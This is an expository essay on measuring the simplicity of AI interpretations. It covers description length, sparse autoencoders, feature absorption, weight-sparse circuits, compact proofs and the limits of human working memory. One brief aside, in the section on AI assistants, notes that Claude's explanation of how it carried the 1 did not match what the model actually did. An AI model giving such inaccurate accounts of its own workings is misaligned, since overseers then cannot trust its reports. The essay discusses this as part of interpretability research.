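Suppose that in the bank's explanations it takes 4 bits to name a variable and 8 to give a threshold, so each comparison takes 12. The short rule has two comparisons and takes 24 bits. The tree takes 63 × 12 bits for its questions and 64 for its outcomes, or 820 in all. If the rule matches the classifier on 90 per cent of applicants and the tree on 99 per cent, the corrections need about 0.47 bits per applicant for the rule and 0.08 for the tree. For 1,000 applicants, the total is 493 bits with the rule and 901 with the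 tree, so the rule gives the shorter description. For 10,000 applicants, the totals are 4,714 and 1,628, so the tree's is much shorter.

The principle therefore determines how much added complexity a gain in faithfulness justifies, which a count of parts cannot do. But the interpretation it favors changes at about 2,050 applicants, even though having more applicants doesn't make the tree any easier for a loan officer to follow. The principle picks out the best summary of a body of data, and it takes a separate argument to show that this summary is also the easiest for a person to follow.

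Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine someone sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, lists the active features and how strongly each is active. The dictionary costs the same however many tokens follow, so with enough data the lists dominate. The cost of one list is at most about

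L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, D is the number of features in the dictionary, and B is the number of bits for each feature's strength.

Under this formula, fewer active features can need a longer description. Suppose two sparse autoencoders copy the activations equally well, one with 20 active features out of 16,384 and the other with 18 out of 65,536. Naming a feature takes 14 bits in the smaller dictionary and 16 in the larger, so naming all the active features takes 280 bits in the smaller and 288 in the larger.

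| What the sender transmits for each token | 20 of 16,384 | 18 of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the active features | 20 × 14 = 280 bits | 18 × 16 = 288 bits |
| Names, with 8 bits for each strength | 20 × 22 = 440 bits | 18 × 24 = 432 bits |
| The same, without spending bits on the order of the names | 378.9 bits | 379.5 bits |

The smaller dictionary gives the shorter description if the sender transmits only names, and the larger one does if the sender adds strengths at 8 bits each. The two are equal at 4 bits per strength. The order of the names carries no information, and a code that leaves it out makes the smaller dictionary's description slightly shorter again, even with 8-bit strengths. The sender may also have to transmit the dictionary itself. If each direction consists of 768 numbers of 8 bits, the larger dictionary takes 302 million more bits to send, and a saving of 8 bits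 per token makes up for that only after about 38 million tokens. All of these codes are valid, so saying that one sparse autoencoder is simpler than another means little without specifying the code.

Larger differences in description length remain when the code changes. Ayonrinde and colleagues considered a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 65 of its 25,000 features active on each token. At 7 bits for each active feature's strength, describing a token takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376. For the sparsest possible case, they imagined a dictionary with a separate feature for every sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits for this, nearly all of them used to name the feature. (The paper prints 13,993, the result of multiplying by 7 instead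 of adding it.) By either figure, the sparsest dictionary gives a longer description than the sparse autoencoder. The comparison slightly favours the sparse autoencoder, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations and the alternatives lose nothing.

A short description can also be unreadable, like a compressed file opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition, independent additivity, which requires that a reader can understand each feature separately and that an explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations.

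One test of description length compared sparse autoencoders that reconstructed pictures of handwritten digits with equal error. Narrow dictionaries with many active features contained dots and small fragments. Very wide ones with few active features contained nearly whole digits, much like copies of the training pictures. The description was shortest in between, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes are also what most people would call the parts of a digit, but the test used a single simple data set and the features were judged by eye.

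Description length can also limit feature splitting, in which a dictionary replaces a few general features with a larger number of specific ones. Suppose properties A and B each occur in half of all inputs, independently. With one feature for each property, an average of one feature is active per input. Splitting these into "only A", "only B" and "both" lowers the average to 0.75, so the split dictionary is simpler when measured by the number of active features. But if the sender encodes each feature separately, stating which features are active takes 2 bits per input without the split and 2.43 with it. The split shortens the description only if A and B usually occur together. For example, if both occur in 45 per cent of inputs and each occurs alone in 5 per cent, the description takes 1.57 bits with the split and still takes 2 without it.

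### Short descriptions of a network's weights

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a short description of the weights that do the computing. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network could be perfectly accurate, but it would be needlessly long, and each neuron would do several unrelated things.

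Attribution-based parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list θ and looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ. The components must add up to θ, as few of them as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple in itself. A component can extend over many neurons and layers. For example, if a network stored the fact that the sky is blue in one component, removing that component should change the output only on inputs that depend on that fact.

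During training, the method estimates how much each component influences the output on a given input. It keeps only the most influential ones, runs the network on their sum, and adjusts them until the output matches that of the full network. To keep the components simple, it also penalises

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is in use on input x and 0 otherwise, and P_c,l is the component's share of the weight matrix in layer l. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it responds to. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. (In practice the method uses a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise.) Braun and colleagues tested it on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered them with small errors.

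Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder gives short descriptions of activations, and their method gives short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, including what happens when pieces of the weights interact through the network's nonlinear functions. They regard the length of the list of weights as a proxy for that, and say that nobody yet has a principled, general measure of the simplicity of one piece's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list the right measure of simplicity as an open question in the field.

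### Transformers trained with few connections

Engineers can also make the network itself sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. Within every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

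They then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed it to a fixed standard, removing nodes (neurons and other small units) by freezing them at their average activation. They scored each model by the average number of edges in its circuits. Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit did not hurt performance on the task, but removing only the circuit severely reduced it.

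One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. An early layer computes two values for each token, one for whether it is a quotation mark and the other for which kind. A later attention head, a unit that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first value to find the opening mark. It then copies the second value to the end of the quoted text, where that value determines the closing mark.

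Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts a double bracket if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. When they tested the complete model, it did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about inputs outside the original task is much better evidence of understanding than a low edge count.

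However, the edge counts leave out connections that the circuits don't use. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. For the bracket circuit there are 283 such edges, and another 1,217 belong to units that the simplified description omits. An explanation can be small for one task even though its parts do other things elsewhere, and some of the nodes had additional meanings in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits by hand because they looked simple, and a researcher spent about a day on each. They describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability.

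Counting and description length also give different results here. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, the model became more capable and its circuits became smaller. But they estimate that the bits needed to specify which weights are non-zero grow in proportion to L₀ × log N, where L₀ is now the number of non-zero weights and N is the total number of weights. The larger model therefore has a longer total description, even though the circuit for each task has a shorter one.

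A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They have made some progress in coupling a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changing a node in the sparse model changes the dense model's behaviour in the expected way.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the few remaining weights mean anything individually. They set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is a number from 200 upwards". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. A good rule had to account for at least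 three quarters of the weight's effect in the first test and at most a quarter in the second, apply to no more than half of all tokens, and keep working on new text.

In one of OpenAI's sparse models, about 15 per cent of the non-zero weights had a short description that worked. In a pair of models with the same architecture, trained on children's stories, the figure was 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. Since the pair differed mainly in sparsity, this is fairly direct evidence that simple structure makes meaningful parts more common. But a model can have simple structure while most of its parts are not meaningful. Around nine in ten of the sparse model's non-zero weights had no short description that worked, though about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects did have one.

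### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured understanding by how much it shortens a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and tried to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some value. Someone with no understanding of the model can prove this by running it on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs and counting the correct answers.

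Examining the weights revealed a simple method. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that received the most. Someone who knows this can check the attention and the copying separately instead of trying every input. The proof must assume the worst case for anything the interpretation leaves out, so an inaccurate interpretation produces a weak guarantee.

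| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 per cent |
| Check the model's main pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3 per cent |
| Also use the simple account of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2 per cent |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof lowers the guarantee by almost thirty points, although the models' actual accuracy is unchanged. The lost points measure what the simple account fails to capture. A proof's length has to be judged together with its guarantee, because proving that accuracy is at least zero is trivial.

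Gross and colleagues constructed 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs were associated with greater understanding. They measured understanding by how many dimensions of the model's behaviour a proof left unexplained, with fewer meaning greater understanding. The association follows partly from this measure, because a proof that leaves more behaviour unexplained involves checking more cases. Their finding that more faithful interpretations gave better guarantees at a given proof length is more informative, though they call the evidence suggestive.

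The method has been hard to extend. Networks contain small irregularities with no apparent structure, and assuming the worst case for each one compounds the errors until the guarantee is useless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later proofs covered networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations, and that more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. The main obstacle now is having to write each proof by hand. The paper proposes building proofs from crosscoders instead, which are related to sparse autoencoders and can describe several layers at once.

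### Complexity hidden inside the parts

Every count of parts depends on what is treated as one part. The bank could define an "unsuitable applicant" as anyone its 63-question tree would refuse, and then give the officer the single-condition rule "refuse unsuitable applicants". Ayonrinde and Jaburi object more generally that parsimony counts very complex and very simple things alike as single entities. Features can hide complexity in the same way. When researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions learned by a first, a feature for "Einstein" split into pieces such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

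Description length counters the bank's trick because the sender must transmit the definition along with the rule. The rule takes only a few bits, but the definition still takes 820 bits. The penalty on rank in parameter decomposition serves a similar purpose, since merging many simple components into one produces a component of higher rank.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a harder case, in which someone invents a separate component for every input in the training data and chooses its weights so that it alone gives the right output there. Each input would then need exactly one component, possibly of low rank. The explanation would appear extremely simple, but it would be a giant lookup table with no connection to how the network works. To exclude this, they require that the output stay correct when someone removes any combination of the unimportant components, not only all of them at once.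 The lookup table fails this test because components made for other inputs would interfere with the right one if they remained.

In practice this protection is incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues used an automated search to find the most damaging combinations of removals. The change in the model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, where zero means no change. The researchers are not sure how much robustness to require. Requiring complete robustness can rule out good explanations, because small random effects in circuits that hardly matter may add up when someone selects the worst combination.

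A short explanation can also be complex because it takes a lot of work to apply. "Refuse if the account number is prime" has one condition and a familiar definition, but checking it for a twelve-digit number is laborious. Computational depth, a measure that Kushwaha and colleagues discuss, is high for descriptions that are short but take a long time to unpack. The length of a compact proof is measured in arithmetic operations, so it includes this work, which a count of conditions leaves out.

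### Dependence on the chosen language

The officer's rule about debts and income needs one comparison if the language has a term for total debt. If the language has terms only for individual loans, the rule is longer because it must first add them up. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, also depends on the language in which the program is written. Changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This amount is negligible for a very long description, but the translator could be longer than an explanation of a few hundred bits, the size a person might read. There is also no general procedure for calculating Kolmogorov complexity.

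Sparse autoencoders describe activations in a language of straight directions, which fits some concepts badly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that a Llama model with eight billion parameters arranges the days of the week in a circle and colours on a curved surface. These shapes affect the model's behaviour, since moving the activations gradually from Wednesday towards Thursday gradually changed its predictions. A sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape with a small group of directions used together across the whole shape, or with many features that each cover one small region. Bhalla and colleagues found that real sparse autoencoders tend to mix the two, with many redundant features. The number of features then depends as much on the language as on the network. A language with a term for the whole circle could describe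 the days of the week with one object and one angle.

One reply is to fix the language before comparing anything. Gao and colleagues used the same definition of an edge and the same pruning method for sparse and dense networks, so the 16-fold difference they found does not come from a change of language. The other reply is to choose a language that suits the purpose. Bhalla and colleagues want curved shapes to be the basic units and propose finding them by looking for groups of features that tend to appear together or to exclude one another. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, description length is always relative to background knowledge. If that knowledge is the reader's own, a familiar term adds little length, while an unfamiliar one adds the length of its definition. But the measure then depends on what the reader already understands and is no longer purely structural.

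### Feature absorption

Pressure for sparsity can make a feature stop matching its label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, a task with a clear correct answer. In a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S. It stayed inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word, and a feature for variants of "short" was active instead.

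The specific "short" feature had absorbed the general "starts with S" feature, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching the "short" feature off strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed that component first.

This is because absorption leaves one fewer feature active. In one of their toy examples, a general feature is active on 25 per cent of inputs, and a specific feature is active on 5 per cent, only when the general one is. A correct dictionary has an average of 0.30 active features per input. If the dictionary instead adds the general direction to the specific feature and leaves the general feature off whenever the specific one is on, it reproduces the activations equally well with an average of 0.25. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption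 lowers the training loss in this situation, and it can arise wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

They found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over. *SAEBench* includes an extended version that also detects partial absorption and cases where several features take over together. The gaps are hard to notice, since a "starts with S" feature that misses an arbitrary 5 per cent of S-words still looks right in its strongest examples. Such gaps matter little for spelling, but they would be serious in a feature someone relied on to detect deception.

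Too much sparsity also mixes distinct concepts that tend to occur together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained a sparse autoencoder that could use only 5 at a time. Every feature it learned was a mixture of the true ones. An autoencoder given the true features and the same limit had a reconstruction error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed one. A researcher who compared the two by sparsity and reconstruction error, as is usual, would therefore have chosen the mixed one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most sparse autoencoders in common use have too few active features.

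These results count against minimising the number of active features, but not against every structural measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number by measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another, because directions that mix several features have some of those features in common. In their artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the true value of 11. On Gemma 2 2B, the number chosen this way also performed best on tests that used a few features to predict known properties of text.

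Another remedy is to change the training. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes dictionaries trained to reconstruct the activations several times, first with only a small initial group of features and then with larger and larger groups. A specific feature outside the initial group cannot replace a general feature inside it, because the initial group must also reconstruct the activations without that specific feature. In a toy model with general and specific features, this training kept the general features active where an ordinary sparse autoencoder switched them off. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes both absorption and unwanted splitting to sparsity being only a proxy for interpretability.

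Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description length does not automatically prevent absorption. In the toy example with frequencies of 25 and 5 per cent, the correct dictionary takes 1.10 bits per input and the absorbed one 1.01 if the sender encodes each feature separately. But Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggest codes for hierarchies such as "animal" and "bird", in which the sender encodes the specific feature only when the general one is active. With such a code, the correct dictionary needs 0.99 bits, less than the absorbed one.

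## The argument from limits on human memory and attention

It takes no reader to count the questions in a decision tree or to calculate a description length. But when people defend such measures, they usually point to the reader, who can keep only so much in mind. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a model through an interpretation, a person has to hold its parts in mind and work through how they produce the output.
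2. A person can hold only a few parts in mind at once, and can work through only so many steps in the time available.
3. So if an interpretation exceeds these limits, the person does not understand the model through it, whatever its parts mean.

Lipton used these limits to give some meaning to the vague phrase "reasonable time". Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, objected more generally to theories that assume people have "God's brain", and called for realism about the resources people have.

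If the argument is sound, bounded structure is necessary for understanding, but it may not be sufficient. The loan officer can remember the bank's short rule written in symbols without knowing what it is about.

The argument also supports only an upper limit on complexity. If the officer can handle both a rule with two conditions and a rule with three, the premises give no reason to prefer the shorter one. That would take a further premise, for instance that effort and mistakes grow with every added part. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, a paper on why people value some explanations more than others, suggest that simple explanations may take less effort to apply and lead to fewer mistakes. Experiments are needed to measure how much difference this makes.

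### The human window

In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a chess program at a computing conference in Toronto. It played only one kind of endgame, in which one side has a king and queen and the other a king and rook. Thompson had worked backwards through all of the about four million possible positions and stored the best move for each in a table. The side with the queen can win from nearly all of them, and chess masters expect to do so against any human opponent. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the program and could not win, even after many attempts.

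*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) reports that Berliner and Day failed because the program repeatedly separated its king and rook. Players learn never to separate them in this ending because they assume the rook needs the king's protection against the queen. Each time, the program followed a narrow path that put off defeat for as long as possible. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but neither the program nor Thompson could provide any explanation except that the move was in the table.

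A program can also play the ending without a table, by searching ahead through every sequence of moves and replies. This takes very little memory, because the rules of chess are short, but an enormous amount of calculation. To justify a move, the program could print its whole search, but that might contain a hundred million positions, far too many for anyone to take in. Donald Michie, who studied machine intelligence in Edinburgh, gave the name "human window" to the range between these extremes, where a program needs no more memory or calculation than a person could manage. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) treated intelligibility to the user as a further requirement for programs that learn, beyond making information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper.

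Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, restate the idea as an overlap between programs that a person can carry out and programs that a person can understand. They compare four ways of playing Thompson's ending:

| Program | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person understand why it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of four million positions | Yes, by looking up the position | No |
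| Full search from the rules of chess | No, because memory fails after a few moves and replies | Yes |
| Rules that pair kinds of position with moves | Yes | Yes, if people can recognise the kinds of position |
| Rules that pair kinds of position with smaller goals, and a short search for each goal | Yes | Yes |

Every part of Thompson's table is meaningful, which is unusual for a bad explanation. Each entry involves only kings, a queen, a rook and some squares, and using it takes one step. But the masters had nothing to connect the four million entries. The example therefore supports the claim that an explanation can be too large to understand even when the reader understands each part.

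Michie and Johnston, however, describe the fault as a lack of concepts. The table contained no goals, risks or themes, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. That one idea covers a great many positions, so a program built from such ideas would also be much smaller than the table. In this case, a lack of concepts and an excess of parts are nearly the same fault. Michie and Johnston therefore ask for memory and reasoning on a human scale, and also for information in the form of concepts the user already has.

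They worried more about air traffic control and nuclear power than about chess. Similar problems had already occurred in the 1970s, when, as van Emden and Vellino recount, the Hoogovens company put a computer in control of a steel rolling mill and kept the operators on as supervisors. The operators could not understand what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was performing well, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they needed to. This is weaker evidence for the argument than the chess table, because the operators may have been confused less by the program's size than by its strange behaviour.

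### How much a person can hold and read

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds items while reasoning with them. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments and estimated about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. By either estimate, many published interpretations have too many parts to hold in working memory at once. A sparse autoencoder commonly has dozens of features active on a single token, and even Gao and colleagues' simple circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes.

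Michie and Johnston also estimate, with errors of around 50 per cent, that a person takes in about 30 bits a second and makes about 18 elementary mental discriminations a second. At one discrimination per position, a person would need 64 days without sleep to explain one move by going through a search of a hundred million positions.

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) apply the same kind of arithmetic to language models. An open model's weights and code together describe its behaviour completely. A small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, with 4.6 characters to a word, so someone who read without pause for a year would get through about 575 million characters, or roughly 4 billion bits at 7 bits per character. Reading the weights would therefore take 14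 years, or 59 years at Michie and Johnston's 30 bits a second. Memorising them is even less feasible, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

These figures rule out a complete list of weights as an interpretation, but they do little to help choose between the interpretations people actually propose. The loan officer can read the bank's 63-question tree, which takes 820 bits, in less than half a minute at 30 bits a second, but still cannot hold it all in mind. For interpretations of this size, working memory is a much tighter limit than reading speed.

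Suzuki and Wang go on to prove that four conditions cannot all hold together: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short. Leaving out some smaller terms, their inequality is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + E ≥ C(y|x)

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to output y on input x, E is the length of the explanation in bits, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer work out the model's probabilities, which can then be used to specify y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and this code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length must be at least C(y|x). If the model performs well, −log₂ Q(y|x) is small, and the explanation has to make up the rest of that length.

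They treat shortness only as a necessary condition for an interpretable explanation, which is all an impossibility proof requires. They also consider the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They answer that a one-line program produces the same text, so a short explanation exists.

The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. The minimum length set by the theorem is also much less than 56 billion bits, which is the length of one particular explanation, the weights, and a shorter one might exist. A program can always produce an answer by containing it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the answer itself. For an answer of 3,000 characters, that is about 21,000 bits, or three minutes' reading.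 The inequality therefore does not show that a faithful explanation of one response must be too long for a person to read.

### Chunks that depend on meaning

Miller stressed that memory is limited by the number of chunks, the units that a person handles as one item however complex they are. Most people who see the letters CIAFBINSA for a moment will struggle to repeat all nine, but anyone who notices the CIA, the FBI and the NSA has only three things to remember. The same letters in the order SFBNCIIAA don't form familiar groups. Miller described a man who learned to group binary digits and rename each group, and who could then repeat about 40 digits in a row.

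This undermines the last part of the argument's conclusion, "whatever its parts mean". Two interpretations with the same number of parts can make very different demands on memory, depending on which parts the reader can group. An officer who reads the bank's long tree in familiar terms may be able to group a dozen of its questions as "too much debt" and another dozen as "unsteady income". If the labels A1 to A15 replace those terms, the officer has no basis for grouping the questions.

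The limit still holds, however, if it applies to chunks. An interpretation is too much for a reader if too many chunks remain after the reader has grouped its parts as far as the reader's concepts allow. This version of the argument is sound, but the number of chunks is not a purely structural measure because it depends on the reader's concepts, just as some measures of description length depend on the reader's background knowledge. The number of parts is still a good guide when the reader has no relevant concepts. The argument is therefore strongest for features that mean nothing to the reader, because a person can hold only about four of them in mind at once.

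Chunks also take time to unpack. By Michie and Johnston's figures, a person takes two seconds to reach a chunk in long-term memory and then recalls its elements at three per second, so a chunk of 12 elements takes six seconds. Grouping can make an interpretation less faithful to the model. If some of the questions that the officer groups under "too much debt" serve a different function in the classifier, the officer's version is easier to remember but partly wrong.

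### Notes, software and AI assistants

The first premise is too strict if "hold in mind" means "without any aids". Almost everyone writes down intermediate results when doing long division, and a loan officer with a pencil can follow a decision tree of any depth.

Notes relieve working memory but do not make anyone read faster. Software can do the calculation, but someone who wants to follow each step still has to go through it. The limits of four and seven items are therefore a poor guide to how long a written explanation can be, while reading every weight would still take 14 years.

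Michie and Johnston found an early version of the reply in Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who turns down the invention of writing because people would rely on external signs and stop using their own memory and understanding. Socrates adds that a reader who asks what a written text means only gets the same words again. Thompson's table is an external memory of this kind. By consulting it, Berliner and Day could have played every move perfectly without knowing why any of them was good.

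Notes can help people understand, and that reply would go too far if it denied this. Mathematicians understand many proofs that they could not have followed without paper. But someone who has understood a long proof can usually explain in a few sentences how it works, and those sentences fit into working memory. Paper helps a reader reach that short explanation but does not remove the need for it.

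An AI assistant is harder to dismiss than a written page because it can answer follow-up questions. The officer could ask whether the tree ever refuses someone with no debts, and the assistant could check all 64 paths. But its answer is another interpretation, which has to be both true and short enough for the officer to follow. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was easy to follow but did not describe what the model had done. To check the assistant's work, the officer would have to go through the long tree again. An officer who trusts the assistant instead knows the answer without understanding why the tree produces it, though for many purposes the answer may be enough.

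### Explanations in modules

People also understand things far too large to hold in working memory by taking them one piece at a time. Suppose a reader can hold four items, and an explanation is a hierarchy in which every entry divides into four. Three levels are enough for the 64 endpoints of the bank's tree. Eleven levels cover about 4.2 million items, enough for Thompson's table, and 17 levels cover about 17 billion, enough for every weight in the 7-billion-weight model. Because the reader never has more than four items in view, working memory alone doesn't limit the total size of an explanation.

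Such a hierarchy is hard to build. Each entry needs a short description that is true of everything beneath it, and the inner workings of each module must depend very little on those of the others. Nobody knows how to divide a language model's weights this way. Ayonrinde and colleagues place a similar condition, independent additivity, on sparse autoencoder features.

People can also struggle to follow a large number of modules, even if each one is simple. Van Emden and Vellino point out that someone could divide the chess ending into many small subgames that each make sense to a person, but nobody could play from the complete set. Interpretability researchers have a related problem. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they mostly study circuits individually and pay less attention to how circuits combine. One exception is the induction head, a unit that helps a model continue patterns from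 earlier in the text. Models use induction heads for many tasks, so explaining one helps explain a lot of behaviour.

The argument from memory is therefore an argument for modules that each have few parts, few connections to other modules, and a summary that can stand in for their contents. This criterion is still structural, but neither the total number of parts nor the total description length measures it.

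### Experts and novices

The limit varies from reader to reader. A radiologist sees a pattern in an x-ray where a patient sees grey patches, and a chess master takes in at a glance a position that a beginner has to study piece by piece. If limits vary this much, "beyond human capacity" may seem to have no definite meaning.

The variation is mostly in what people know. Michie and Johnston report that people with a gift for mental arithmetic are good at quickly finding a plan that makes the arithmetic easy, and do not have especially fast brains. On this account, an expert has about as much room in working memory as anyone else but fills it with larger chunks. The range is also narrow compared with the size of modern networks. No amount of practice would let someone memorise 56 billion bits, which is 240,000 times the record for memorising digits of pi.

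An expert in a subject may not understand a model that deals with the same subject. Berliner and Day had as many useful chess concepts as almost anyone, but knowing that the king and rook belong together made the program's best moves look like mistakes to them. A loan officer with 20 years' experience could have the same trouble with a classifier that relies on patterns no loan officer uses.

Whether an interpretation is simple enough therefore depends on who must understand it and how much time that person has. An auditor with a week might understand the bank's long tree, but an officer with a customer waiting would not.

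### A reader without limits

The argument assumes that readers have limited memory and attention, so it gives no reason to offer a small interpretation instead of a large one to a reader who could hold all 7 billion weights in mind and follow every calculation instantly. If simplicity would still matter in that case, it must have some value that does not come from human limits.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that adding complexity to an explanation never stops it from being one. For example, someone can explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by saying that a magnet was nearby and that magnets attract iron. A longer version might add the distance, the friction and several more detailed laws. It would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow from the laws and the facts, which is what made the short version an explanation.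 They make similar arguments for explanations that cite statistics, causes or mechanisms.

They then apply this to a network with 18 layers that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Anyone can explain one of its grades by deducing it from the full list of weights, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable grade. So the network is already explainable, in a broad sense of "explanation" that includes accounts no person could follow. Its complexity can still prevent understanding, which requires an explanation and some further condition. Most philosophers take that condition to involve a relation between the explanation and its audience. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. A reader with unlimited memory and attention would understand the original explanation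 and need no interpretation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss almost the same list and judge it differently. They call the complete record of a network's calculation on an input its "straightforward explanation". They accept that it is valid, accurate and consistent, and that it traces causes step by step, but they do not consider it a good explanation because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately, uses no general principle and predicts nothing new. Most of these faults have little to do with memory. A reader with unlimited memory and attention who had the records for a million inputs would still have to work out what those inputs have in common, but presumably could.

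Their judgment rests on what they call the explanatory virtues, which are properties that reliably indicate that an explanation is true. They distinguish these from the properties that researchers happen to value. The framework draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science, and covers such virtues as accuracy, unification (connecting many observations) and fruitfulness (success on observations that were not available when someone devised the explanation). They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between valid explanations. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves

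log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. In the bank's code, an extra comparison costs 12 bits. If a rule matches the classifier on 90 per cent of applicants, putting one mistake right saves about 3.2 bits. An exception that corrects one applicant therefore makes the explanation worse, and an exception that corrects four makes it slightly better. The reader's memory does not enter into this calculation.

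Wojtowicz and DeDeo reach a similar conclusion from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation given the data. The logarithm of that probability is the sum of a term for how well the explanation fits the data and a term for its prior probability, minus a constant that is the same for every explanation. Simplicity is part of the prior term. Without this term, people could almost always improve an explanation by adding exceptions and hidden mechanisms. A conspiracy theory, for instance, connects many facts, which counts in its favour, but it does so by assuming a complicated set of hidden causes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat the limits of human memory, ease of teaching and beauty as separate reasons to like simple explanations.

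Philosophers disagree about whether an ideal reasoner should prefer good explanations. On one view, the preference is a rule of thumb that people with limited cognitive capacity use to approximate calculations of probability, and a reasoner who could do the calculations would not need it. On another, the quality of an explanation should shape the prior probabilities themselves, so the preference would apply to any reasoner.

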